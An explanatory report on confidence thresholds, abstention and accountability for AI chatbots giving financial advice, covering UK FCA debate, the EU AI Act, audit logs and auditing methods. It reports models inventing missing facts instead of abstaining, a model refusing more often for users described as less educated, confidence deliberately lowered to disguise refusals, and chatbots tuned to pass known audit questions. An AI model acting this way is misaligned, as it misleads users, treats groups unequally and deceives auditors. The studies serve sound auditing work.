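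These were small models, and the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved less from the training than from the instruction alone. A large commercial model may respond differently, and none of the questions concerned debts or medicines. But makers train commercial models on far more than one question, usually to improve something else, and this could change how willing the models are to decline.

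### Reasoning training and the loss of caution

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including many questions that a careful person would not answer outright. In one example, a dog owner who has been told to give 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model passes if it admits that it doesn't know, points out what is missing or adds a suitable caveat, so the test covers both declining and hedging.

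The researchers compared two models given extra training in reasoning with versions that had not received it. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average when they should have. They tended to invent the missing facts, sometimes after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Longer reasoning made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at recognising unanswerable ones. Another comparison followed one family of open models through successive stages of training, and the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention.

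This is what the scoring argument of Kalai and colleagues would predict, since rewarding right answers and giving no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. It also means that a maker trying to improve a model's mathematics could unintentionally produce one that assumes Ray's kidneys are healthy instead of asking.

The models tested, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, and current models may do much better. The 24% comes from only two reasoning models. A small language model marked the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked by hand. However, the original Qwen3 models in Li and Gu's later study failed to decline about half of the unanswerable questions, so the problem had not disappeared from newer open models.

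In both studies, an instruction in the prompt made models abstain more often. A maker who wants more caution can add such an instruction, but deleting a sentence from a system prompt could undo much of the effect. Users would not know when the change was made unless the maker published the date.

Evidence on financial questions is thinner. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* cites a Guardian report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told people they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a tax-free British savings account. The limit is £20,000, so anyone who followed the advice would have broken the tax authority's rules. This error shows that a chatbot can answer plainly when it should not, but finding the error rate would require putting a large set of questions to the models and recording the hedges and refusals as well as the mistakes.

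### The British dispute over regulated advice

In the UK, the debate is about whether anyone should be held responsible for such mistakes. The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to review AI in consumer finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA published on 6 July, found that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while only 9% use traditional advice.

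British financial regulation applies to activities, so a company needs the FCA's authorisation to carry on an activity listed by the Treasury, such as advising on investments, "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. Regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance gives information or narrows the options without making one.

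Suppose Ruth lives in Britain and tells a chatbot that she has a £3,000 bonus, owes £6,000 on a credit card and won't need the bonus for five years. She asks which fund to buy, and it names one. The same answer from an employee of her bank would very probably be regulated advice. But the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* states that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the regulator thinks tools built specifically to give financial advice probably would be. On this view, whether an answer is regulated depends more on the tool's purpose than on the answer's content.

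Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, disputes this. He asked several widely available models for specific financial advice and argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". Ruth's case fits the definition of advice, since she described her circumstances and received a recommendation based on them. Mills also accepts that chatbots may give recommendations that are more personal than those regulated firms can give under targeted support.

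The test of acting "by way of business" is harder to apply. A maker that sells subscriptions and answers questions about money all day is acting continuously and commercially. However, the same product also writes code and plans holidays, and the maker may earn nothing from the fund Ruth buys. That defence would be much weaker if the maker took referral fees or sold places in its recommendations, and Mills expects business models to move in this direction. The FCA's position is its current reading of the law, and Mills, its own reviewer, lists how the business test applies to general-purpose tools among the questions it still has to examine.

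Regulated firms also have a commercial grievance. A firm offering targeted support might have to turn Ruth away because of her card debt, while no such exclusion stops a chatbot from recommending a fund to her. Investment International quoted an adviser at PIMFA, a trade body for investment firms, who welcomed Mills's call to reconsider the boundary and wanted a level playing field, which could mean stricter rules for chatbots or looser ones for firms. Mills suggests the FCA might eventually allow firms to use AI on a more individual basis if the technology becomes more reliable.

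### Disclaimers instead of new law

Mills recommended that the FCA finish a review of general-purpose chatbots within three to six months, by early January 2027 at the latest. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary or leave things as they are. He thought guidance could provide early clarity without new legislation. For the longer term, he recommended that the FCA consider asking for stronger powers.

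The FCA responded in October, when its chief data officer gave a speech calling on AI providers to explain the limits of their financial information and advice through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Rusu, 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, quoted in Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). EconoTimes reported that the FCA was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work but had set no deadline for the disclaimers. Three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said it would not advocate legislative change on AI despite the risks (Professional Adviser, 2026, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*).

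There is a reasonable case for waiting to legislate, because a law written around today's chatbots might not suit next year's. In June the FCA's chief executive argued in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that AI was developing faster than traditional regulation (Rathi, 2026). But a request for disclaimers leaves makers free to decide what to write, where to put it and whether to comply.

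The wording of a notice would make a large difference. In the FCA's July survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, so most of them would learn nothing new from a notice that "AI can make mistakes". But 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected official schemes to compensate them if the advice went wrong. In a larger survey for the FCA, only 40% of consumers recognised that they would have no formal route to recourse if they acted on a general-purpose tool's advice. A notice that Ruth couldn't take a complaint about the chatbot to the Financial Ombudsman Service would correct a mistake that many people make.

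Even a well-worded notice can't help Ruth decide which answers to check if it appears under all of them. She would see the same sentence below a correct explanation of compound interest and below a wrong ISA limit. A hedge that appeared only when the model was likely to be wrong would help her more. That requires a threshold for when to show the hedge, and the FCA has not asked makers to set or publish one.

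### A named manager and an outside maker

Suppose Ruth's bank puts the same model in its app and, with the FCA's permission, uses it to give investment advice. The recommendation might be worded identically, but it would come from a regulated firm.

| | The bank's assistant | The maker's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the FCA regulate the advice? | Yes | No, on the FCA's current view |
| Who answers to the FCA? | The bank, and the senior manager responsible for that area | Nobody |
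| Where can Ruth complain? | To the bank, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service | To the maker; consumer law may help in some cases |
| Who can change how often the model hedges? | The bank, through its prompt and code, and the maker, through training | The maker |

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a firm assigns each key area of its business to a named manager, whom the FCA must approve. A formal statement sets out the manager's responsibilities, and the manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in that area. Mills notes that this personal accountability may discourage firms from treating fines as a cost of growth.

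The regime would have helped at Two Sigma, where the public accounts identify no manager responsible for the parameters. But it doesn't quite establish who is responsible for a particular threshold. A manager's statement may make her responsible for all of the bank's investment advice without showing who chose the 94% threshold or whether she ever saw it. An investigator would know whom to ask first but would still need a record of the decision.

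The case in the bottom row of the table is more awkward for her. Suppose the maker updates the model, and the share of pension answers with a warning falls from 20% to 5%. The bank has changed nothing, but the FCA's position is that firms remain responsible for AI services that others supply, so she may have to explain a decision the maker took, possibly without realising it. She could detect the drop by asking the assistant the same pension questions every week. A contract that required notice of updates would also help, if the bank were a large enough customer to get one.

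Mills concluded that the regime works well while AI assists people or makes recommendations that they decide on. He expects trouble when AI acts continuously and people only monitor it, because a manager would then struggle to show that she had meaningful control. He lists changes in a model's behaviour over time as one cause, but behaviour can change just as much while a model is only making recommendations, so the difficulty may arise earlier than his scale suggests. Firms told him they wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

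The FCA has begun to publish examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). They cover assigning responsibility and testing results for different groups of customers, but EconoTimes notes that they add no new requirements.

The maker probably has employees who approve each system prompt and each new version of the model, and some of them may know exactly how often the model hedges on questions about investments. But while its chatbot remains outside the regime, the maker doesn't have to give the FCA their names or show that they took reasonable steps. If Ruth buys the fund and loses money, a named manager has to account for the advice only if it came from an app covered by the regime.

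## What outsiders can learn from the answers alone

People outside a company can rarely see its thresholds, but they can ask its chatbot questions and record the responses. Suppose a consumer group asks a bank's chatbot 1,100 pension questions in March and another 1,100 in June. The chatbot declines 20% of them in March and 25% in June. The bank may have raised its threshold, but any one of the changes in this table would produce the same figures.

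| What changed | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | The chatbot declines below 90% confidence, where 20% of its answers fall | It declines below 92%, and another 5% of answers score between 90% and 92% |
| The model | As above | The threshold is still 90%, but a new version scores every answer two points lower |
| The mix of questions | A quarter of the questions are hard; the chatbot declines 50% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones | The rates are the same, but 37.5% of the questions are hard |
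| The prompt | The prompt doesn't mention caution | The prompt urges caution, and the model now declines 5% of questions that it used to answer |

The group can rule out a change in the mix of questions by asking the same ones both times. It couldn't do this with figures from real customers, who may have started asking harder questions after a change in pension law.

Asking more questions won't show whether the threshold or the model's scores changed. The chatbot declines when the score *s* is below 0.90. If a new model lowers every score by 0.02, the chatbot declines when *s* − 0.02 < 0.90, which is the same as *s* < 0.92. It therefore declines exactly the same questions as the old model would with a threshold of 0.92. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because both explanations fit equally well no matter how much data the group collects. A new model would probably also word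 its other answers differently, which is a clue, but many chatbots vary their wording anyway.

### How many questions it takes

Even detecting the rise takes a large sample. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of questions needed in each round:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a change when there was none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 25%. So the group needs about 1,100 questions before the change and as many after it. With 200 in each round, it would miss the rise nearly four times out of five. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take only about 290 questions in each round.

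The questions also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of one question about transfer fees don't count as ten questions, because the chatbot will probably treat them alike.

Reusing the same questions can reduce the number needed. If 5% of the questions move from an answer to a refusal in June and nothing else changes, about 160 questions are enough to detect the change. If the chatbot is less consistent, so that 10% move to a refusal and 5% move the other way, the group needs about 470. But the results from a fixed list apply only to the questions on it, and a company that recognised the list could make its chatbot handle those questions differently.

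### Detecting a change in the model

A tester with direct access to the underlying model can check it for changes much more cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers. They recorded the probabilities each model gave its most likely next tokens and compared each day's averages with the previous day's. In tests on small open models, this method could detect a single extra training step.

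Researchers tracking token probabilities from AI services found 37 suspected changes in just over four months, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. The method detects changes but can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or an edited prompt. It also works only on services that return token probabilities, which were just 23% of those the researchers could reach on one large marketplace. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that uses only the output text, by finding inputs for which even a tiny change in the model can greatly alter the output.

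These methods could help the consumer group if it knew which model the bank rented and could query it directly. If the model looked the same in March and June while refusals rose, a change to the bank's prompt or threshold would be the more likely cause. The group still couldn't tell which one the bank had changed.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The group also has to decide which of its 2,200 responses are refusals. It would probably use software for this, and that software would need its own threshold.

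*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on questions about British public services. It used up to 7,355 questions per model, from a set of 22,066 questions and answers generated from the government's website, gov.uk. A small language model sorted every response into one of six types. Four of these counted as abstention, but only if the sorting model's confidence in the label was above 92.5%. Lowering that threshold to 80% would catch more real refusals, but would also flag more valid answers. If the consumer group lowered its threshold this way between March and June, it would find a rise in refusals even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

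How the measure defines abstention matters as much as the number it produces. It counts an answer with a disclaimer as an answer, so it would miss a change in how often a chatbot hedges. It also counts a response that only corrects a mistaken assumption as abstention. If Ruth asked how to invest the £25,000 she thought she could put in an ISA this year, and the chatbot replied only that the limit was £20,000, the reply would count as abstention even though it saved her from a mistake.

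People who checked the sorting found that it wrongly flagged about 1 valid answer in 150 (0.67%) as a refusal. That error is large relative to the eleven models' measured abstention rates, which ran only from 0% to 1.37% when the prompt contained no examples. It would produce about 49 false refusals in 7,355 questions, and Llama 3.1 8B had only about 52 refusals in total. Subtracting 0.67% from every model's rate wouldn't fix this, because the error must vary between models, given that Qwen3-32B had no refusals at all. The estimate is also rough, since Majithia and colleagues describe checking 100 outputs, too few to measure an error of 1 in 150 reliably.

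A prompt can also raise the abstention rate without urging caution. Adding three sample exchanges to the prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's measured rate from 0.38% to 1.52% on the same questions.

### The answers nobody sees

A refusal also hides the answer that the chatbot would have given. Suppose the bank's chatbot answers 800 of 1,000 questions and declines the other 200. If it would have got 20 of those wrong, it withheld 180 good answers to avoid 20 bad ones. If it would have got 150 wrong, it withheld only 50 good answers to avoid 150 bad ones. The threshold looks far too strict in the first case and sensible in the second, but the tester sees the same 800 answers and 200 refusals in both. Şenol had the same models' answers to every question, and without them could not have counted the right answers that a threshold withheld.

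*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats withheld answers as missing data, like blanks in a survey. It shows that if a system always declines certain questions, a tester can't estimate the quality of its withheld answers to them. The tester can do so if the system has at least a small chance of answering every question and the test questions are independent of its training data.

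They suggest that auditors could require companies to supply a version with such a minimum chance of answering. If the minimum were 5%, each answer to a question the chatbot would normally decline would represent 20 of those questions. The 200 refusals in the example would yield only about ten answers, and if four of those were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. Estimating it to within about seven points either way would take about 4,000 normally declined questions. A company should run the test on a separate copy, because a live chatbot would give customers its lowest-confidence answers. An outsider would learn from this test some of what a bank learns from below-threshold testing.

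Comparisons between systems can mislead if they leave out how often each system declines to answer. Choe and colleagues ran one image classifier with two thresholds, 0.8 and 0.5. The stricter version's answer rate was 20 percentage points lower, and it scored better on the images it did answer. Someone who compared only the answers would have thought it the better model, although both versions used the same classifier.

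### One threshold for everyone

Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, applied a single threshold to all cases in each of five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. They chose collections in which a misleading cue often accompanies the right answer. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose doctors may not know about the fluid yet.

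The models didn't know which group a case belonged to. As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved in all five collections, but some groups gained much less than others. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another:

| | Model answers everything | Model answers half |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the worst-served group | 65% | 75% |
| Accuracy in the next-worst group | 77% | 95% |
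| Gap | 12 points | 20 points |

When a model classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the threshold rose, because the model tended to be more confident about its mistakes in that group. A tester who looked only at the average would have reported an improvement. Jones and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training models to do well on their worst group, but this requires knowing which group every training case belongs to.

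The threshold can also give some groups fewer answers. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), models tend to be less certain about groups that are under-represented in their data, so refusals can add to existing disadvantages. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) set thresholds so that three image models answered about 80% of a set of bird photographs. Coverage in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. They prove that coverage is equal across groups at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. A bank might find a threshold that gives two groups equal coverage, but could lose that equality by changing it.

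Using a different confidence score reduced those gaps to between 4 and 6 points, but it also raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second collection of images, it raised the error rate by about 4 points and did not reliably narrow the gap.

Another option is to set separate thresholds for different groups. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single threshold exceeded their error limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of questions. Setting thresholds by topic and difficulty prevented this in every trial for two of three models on a science quiz, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. A bank that instead set thresholds by customers' age or ethnicity would also have to consider discrimination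 law.

An outsider who compares groups only on the answers they received can miss much of the difference in how the system treats them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes this point about decisions such as lending, where the lender learns the outcome only for people it accepts. Two groups can look equal among accepted applicants even when the lender treats the rejected applicants from each group very differently.

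### Checking whether the uncertainty is real

An institution could also make a model appear uncertain about people it wishes to turn away, so that a refusal looks like ordinary caution. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for this that needs the institution's cooperation but doesn't require it to reveal its model.

The auditor assembles a reference dataset of cases with known outcomes, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The institution commits to its model with a cryptographic method that prevents it from swapping the model later, then runs the model on these cases. The next step is to check calibration by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy at each confidence level. If the model is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is about 60%, it is underconfident by about 30 percentage points.

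The institution then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This proof shows that the scores came from the committed model and that no calibration gap exceeded a preset limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. The result can protect real applicants only if the institution uses the same committed model for them.

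Rabanser and colleagues tested the check on five datasets, using models whose confidence they had lowered for selected cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an audit of accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. But the average calibration error was two to three times as high as before. At the confidence level where the affected cases clustered, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 11 percentage points for a loan model and 33 for a model that estimated age from photographs.

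The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. The estimated time for the age model was 333 seconds per case, or nearly four days for 1,000. Language models are usually far larger than either, so a proof for a bank's chatbot would probably take longer.

The check works only if the reference data include enough of the people affected. In the loan test, they made up about 2% of cases, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 22. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed these cases from the data. An auditor who suspects that a lender is turning away young applicants should therefore include many more of them than a random sample would. If the lender supplies the data, the auditor has to trust that the data are representative.

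A failed calibration check doesn't prove bad intent, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate. The check also covers only the confidence scores, not the threshold, so a lender with perfectly calibrated scores could pass and still decline everyone who scores below 99%.

### What testing does establish

Black-box access means being able to send a system questions and see only its responses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum an audit needs, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. The two positions are compatible, since responses are good evidence of what the system tells people but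 poor evidence of a hidden threshold.

A single response can prove a failure. Suppose a bank promises that an adviser will handle every pension transfer above $50,000. If its chatbot tells a tester to go ahead with an $80,000 transfer, the bank has broken its promise, whatever the chatbot's confidence score was. To prove this, the tester needs only the exact question, the full response and the date.

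Outsiders can also estimate how often a failure occurs by asking many questions. Suppose a tester draws 300 questions at random from a large set about taking ibuprofen with apixaban, and every answer warns of bleeding. The tester can then be 95% confident that the chatbot omits the warning for less than 1% of the questions in that set. If it omits the warning 12 times, the estimated failure rate is 4%, and anyone can read the 12 answers. Neither result applies to other drugs or to later versions of the chatbot.

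Testers can also change one detail of a question and keep the rest the same. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models 1,817 quiz questions, with and without a short description of the user. Claude Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, declined 3.61% of questions without a description and almost 11% when the user was described as a less educated person who spoke English as a second language. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise.

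Those models are old, and the invented descriptions were exaggerated, so the figures don't show how often real users met this problem. More recently, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 706 prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The model's refusal rate on the same prompts differed significantly with the user's stated race. Because the researchers selected prompts with mixed results, the difference across all prompts is probably smaller.

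Poole-Dayan and colleagues could show that Claude withheld answers it was able to give, because it gave them to other users who asked the same questions. But neither experiment could show whether a company had set a threshold that caused the extra refusals.

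## A record that lets others examine a threshold

To explain a refusal or a bad answer, a reviewer has to know which threshold applied, who chose it and why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit log that could hold this information. It records technical events and the human decisions behind them at every stage, from the model's training data to complaints about its answers.

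One of their examples is BankGPT, an invented chatbot that answers bank customers' questions about mortgages. It explains products, estimates what people can afford and directs them to staff, while human loan officers decide who gets a loan. Months after the launch, a customer (call him Leo) complains. He followed the chatbot's advice, and then the bank's underwriters told him the mortgage was unsuitable for his income and risk profile.

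The bank now wants to know which version of the model Leo used, which instructions and settings it had, and who approved them. In many companies the answers are spread over email threads, configuration files and several engineering tools.

### How the audit trail works

Software writes some of the entries, such as "ServingConfigChanged", which records a change to the live system's settings, and "GuardrailTriggered", which records that a safety filter was triggered. Staff write the others. An approval authorises something, such as a launch. A risk waiver allows an exception to the usual controls, and an attestation formally states something, for instance that the bank has completed its tests. Each staff entry names the person who made the decision and gives the reason, the scope and any conditions.

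Every entry has a few basic fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, and the model concerned. An industry could add its own requirements, such as an approval before every launch of a high-risk system. At Two Sigma, staff carried out tickets that nobody had reviewed, and a rule like this would have made the missing approvals easy to find.

The log is append-only, meaning that staff can add entries but not change them. To reveal tampering, the software gives each entry a hash, a short code that changes completely if the input changes at all. It calculates the hash from the entry and the hash before it:

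hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose entry 40 gives a threshold of 0.92 and somebody edits it to 0.95. The entry no longer matches its hash. If they replace the hash too, entry 41 no longer matches, so they have to recalculate every later entry.

In the basic version, someone with full access to the file could do that, because the calculation uses no secret key. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures or outside timestamps for stronger protection. They also write that replaying the chain shows whether anyone has truncated the log, but this is true only when entries are missing from the start or the middle. Deleting the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. A bank could largely solve both problems by sending the latest hash to its outside auditor every night.

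The three researchers published a small Python library that does much of this. It records training runs and live requests, lets staff enter approvals and waivers, and checks the chain for the first mismatch. The library shows that such a log can fit into common tools with little extra code. Their expectation of "modest overhead" is plausible but untested, because they didn't try the library in a working bank, measure how much it slows a chatbot, or ask auditors to investigate a case with it.

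The proposal also has no separate field for a threshold. It calls for a record of settings that materially affect behaviour, but not of "every low-level knob". An engineer might well consider a threshold of 0.92 a low-level knob, so a bank that adopted the proposal would need a rule that every threshold must be logged.

### An entry for one threshold

This is what a configuration entry for BankGPT could look like. All the names and numbers are invented.

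| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Hand off if the score is below 0.92 |
| Version | 7, in force from 2 March 2026; replaces version 6 (0.95) |
| Score | The probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own recommendation is suitable, recalibrated on 2,000 past cases |
| Scope | Questions in English about which mortgage to choose, on the website and in the app |
| Reason | A hand-off costs the bank $40. A wrong recommendation costs the customer $500, not $800 as in version 6. The cost rule gives 1 − 40/500 = 0.92 |
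| Evidence for the $500 | Average loss in 60 complaints from 2025 |
| Evidence for the value | On 1,000 past questions, the chatbot gave 700 answers at 0.95, 18 of them wrong, and 780 answers at 0.92, 23 of them wrong |
| Threshold owner | Elena Park, head of mortgage advice |
| Second approver | David Osei, model risk committee |
| Next review | 1 September 2026, or earlier if the model, prompt or score changes |

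A reviewer can redo the decision from this entry. Lowering the threshold avoided 80 hand-offs in the test, which saved $3,200, and added five wrong answers, which cost $2,500. At the old estimate of $800 per wrong answer, the five would have cost $4,000 and the change would not have been worthwhile.

She can also see how weak the evidence is. Two more wrong answers in the test would have reversed the result even at $500. The $500 figure comes from customers who complained, so it leaves out those who never found out their mortgage was unsuitable, and they may have lost the most. The bank also keeps the $3,200, while its customers bear the $2,500. The reviewer knows to ask Park about these problems, and Park may have good answers.

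The definition of the score matters as much as the threshold's value. If an engineer replaced the score with the percentage given in the model's written output, 0.92 would mean something different, so the entry requires a review after such a change even though the number stays the same.

The second approver checks the evidence and doesn't report to Park, but he can't guarantee that the stated reason is the real one. U.S. Bank's minutes gave a plausible reason for ending its tests and left out the true one. An append-only log would have preserved the plausible reason unchanged. A false reason is harder to maintain if the entry must also include the calculation and the test results, because someone else can reproduce them.

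### An entry for one threshold crossing

On 12 May, a customer called Nora asks BankGPT whether to fix her interest rate for two years or five. The log entry for her case could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and case | 12 May 2026, 14:06; case 48213 |
| Versions | Model 3.2, prompt 11, score 4 |
| Score | 0.89 |
| Threshold in force | 0.92, version 7 |
| Action | Hand-off |
| Answer withheld | Fix for two years |
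| What the customer saw | "A mortgage adviser will call you by 5 p.m. today." |
| Human outcome (added at 16:41) | The adviser called at 16:20 and recommended five years. The withheld answer was unsuitable because the customer expects her income to fall |

The adviser's outcome comes two and a half hours after the hand-off. Existing entries in an append-only log can't be edited, so the system adds the outcome as a second entry with the same case number. The adviser should make her own recommendation before she sees the chatbot's, or she may just agree with it.

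A reviewer can tell from these entries that BankGPT applied the approved value, that Nora reached a person in time and that the hand-off was useful. A reviewer who collects the outcomes of all hand-offs can also count the needless ones, as the physicians did in Utah.

She can't use them to investigate Leo's complaint. His question on 20 April scored 0.93, so BankGPT answered it, and a log that contained only threshold crossings would have no record of his question. If the bank also logs answered cases, his entry shows that he got bad advice under version 7 and would have reached an adviser under version 6. That alone doesn't prove that lowering the threshold was a mistake, because the change also spared other customers a needless wait.

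The bank also needs the answered cases for below-threshold testing, because it can't estimate the number of bad answers from hand-offs alone. Suppose BankGPT answers 7,800 questions in May and hands off 2,200. If an adviser finds six bad answers in a random sample of 200 answered questions, the month's total is probably around 230.

The bank should also log failed hand-offs. Suppose 150 of the 2,200 cases have no second entry a week later. BankGPT told those customers that an adviser would call, but nobody did, so in effect it declined their questions. A monthly count of hand-offs would still show 2,200. Every morning, the bank can search for hand-offs that have no outcome after one working day and call those customers.

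Ojewale and colleagues' library records every request and reply, including requests the system answered, but it mainly stores hashes of the text. A hash can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but it can't be turned back into words. The bank would need to keep the conversation itself elsewhere so that an adviser could judge it.

### Where to keep the value

The entry for version 7 assumes that the threshold is a number in the bank's configuration. This is how the possible places compare:

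| Place | Can a reviewer read the value? | Who can change it? | How can the bank test a new value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, she can only measure the model's behaviour | Whoever trains the model, perhaps unintentionally | Retrain the model and question it again |
| Prompt | Yes, but the model may not follow it | Anyone who can edit the prompt | Run both prompts on the same questions |
| Code | Yes, if she can read code | Engineers, often after a colleague's review | Apply the new value to stored scores |
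| Configuration | Yes | Anyone with write access, unless the bank requires approval | Apply the new value to stored scores |
| Supplier's platform | Only if the supplier shows it | The bank, the supplier or both | Use a test copy, if the supplier offers one |

A threshold is much easier to test when it is set in code or configuration than in the prompt. To find out how many customers a return to 0.95 would affect, the bank can count the stored scores from 0.92 up to 0.95 without rerunning the chatbot. If the threshold is in the prompt, the bank has to rerun the chatbot, because a new number may change the model's estimate or its answer.

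Configuration is probably the best choice for most banks, because a threshold owner who doesn't write software can read it and the bank can correct it quickly. But it is also the easiest to change without anyone noticing, as Two Sigma's parameters were, so the bank should have the software reject any value without a logged approval. A second person often reviews code by default, but that person is usually another engineer, who may not know what a bad mortgage costs.

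A system may have several thresholds in the same file. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes software that scores models on criteria such as transparency and data protection. Each criterion has its own minimum, and the software sends no requests to a model that misses one, however good its overall score. A reviewer who saw only the overall score would not understand why the software had stopped using that model.

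If the threshold is in the weights, the record can include a measurement of the model's behavior instead of a threshold value. An entry such as "model 3.2 declined 61 of 200 test questions on 3 March" lets a reviewer compare that version with the next.

If the bank uses a supplier's platform, it needs the supplier's cooperation to keep this record. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company could publish signed references to entries in its own log, with a few harmless details such as the model's version. BankGPT's log could then refer to the supplier's entry for an update on 4 May. An auditor could confirm that the entry exists and hasn't been altered, without reading the rest of the supplier's log.

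### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically. These events must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the article lists the minimum contents of the log. It has no such list for finance and doesn't mention thresholds or confidence scores.

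Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They should be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article supports having a hand-off but leaves the developer to decide when it should happen.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the company that uses the system. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that built BankGPT for its own customers would probably be both provider and deployer.

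Six months could be too short for mortgage advice, since a customer may not discover that a five-year deal was wrong for him until he tries to leave it in year three. But the Act requires many financial institutions to keep these logs as part of the records they already keep under financial services law, and that law may require them to keep the logs for longer.

The Act's documentation rules are more relevant to thresholds than its logging rules are. Annex IV requires providers to describe their key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. A hand-off threshold could reasonably count as a key design choice. If it does, the entry for version 7 would cover much of what the provider has to write about it.

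All of this depends on whether the system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists two uses in consumer finance as high-risk: evaluating people's creditworthiness, other than to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. General financial advice isn't on the list, so a chatbot that recommends a pension transfer or a fund is probably not high-risk, even though a wrong answer can cost someone more than being refused a loan would.

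BankGPT is harder to classify. Estimating how much Leo can afford to borrow may count as evaluating his creditworthiness, particularly if loan officers rely on the result, but explaining the difference between a two-year and a five-year fix doesn't. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a bank might try to stay outside the rules by labelling the estimate as general information. Dussert notes that the European Commission consulted on draft guidelines for classifying such systems until 23 June 2026.

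These duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections include all four articles. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

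### Guidance for financial firms

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and analyse cases in which staff overrode a model's output. A bank could document a hand-off threshold as part of this work, but the guidance was not written for chatbots and was too general to require an entry like the one for version 7.

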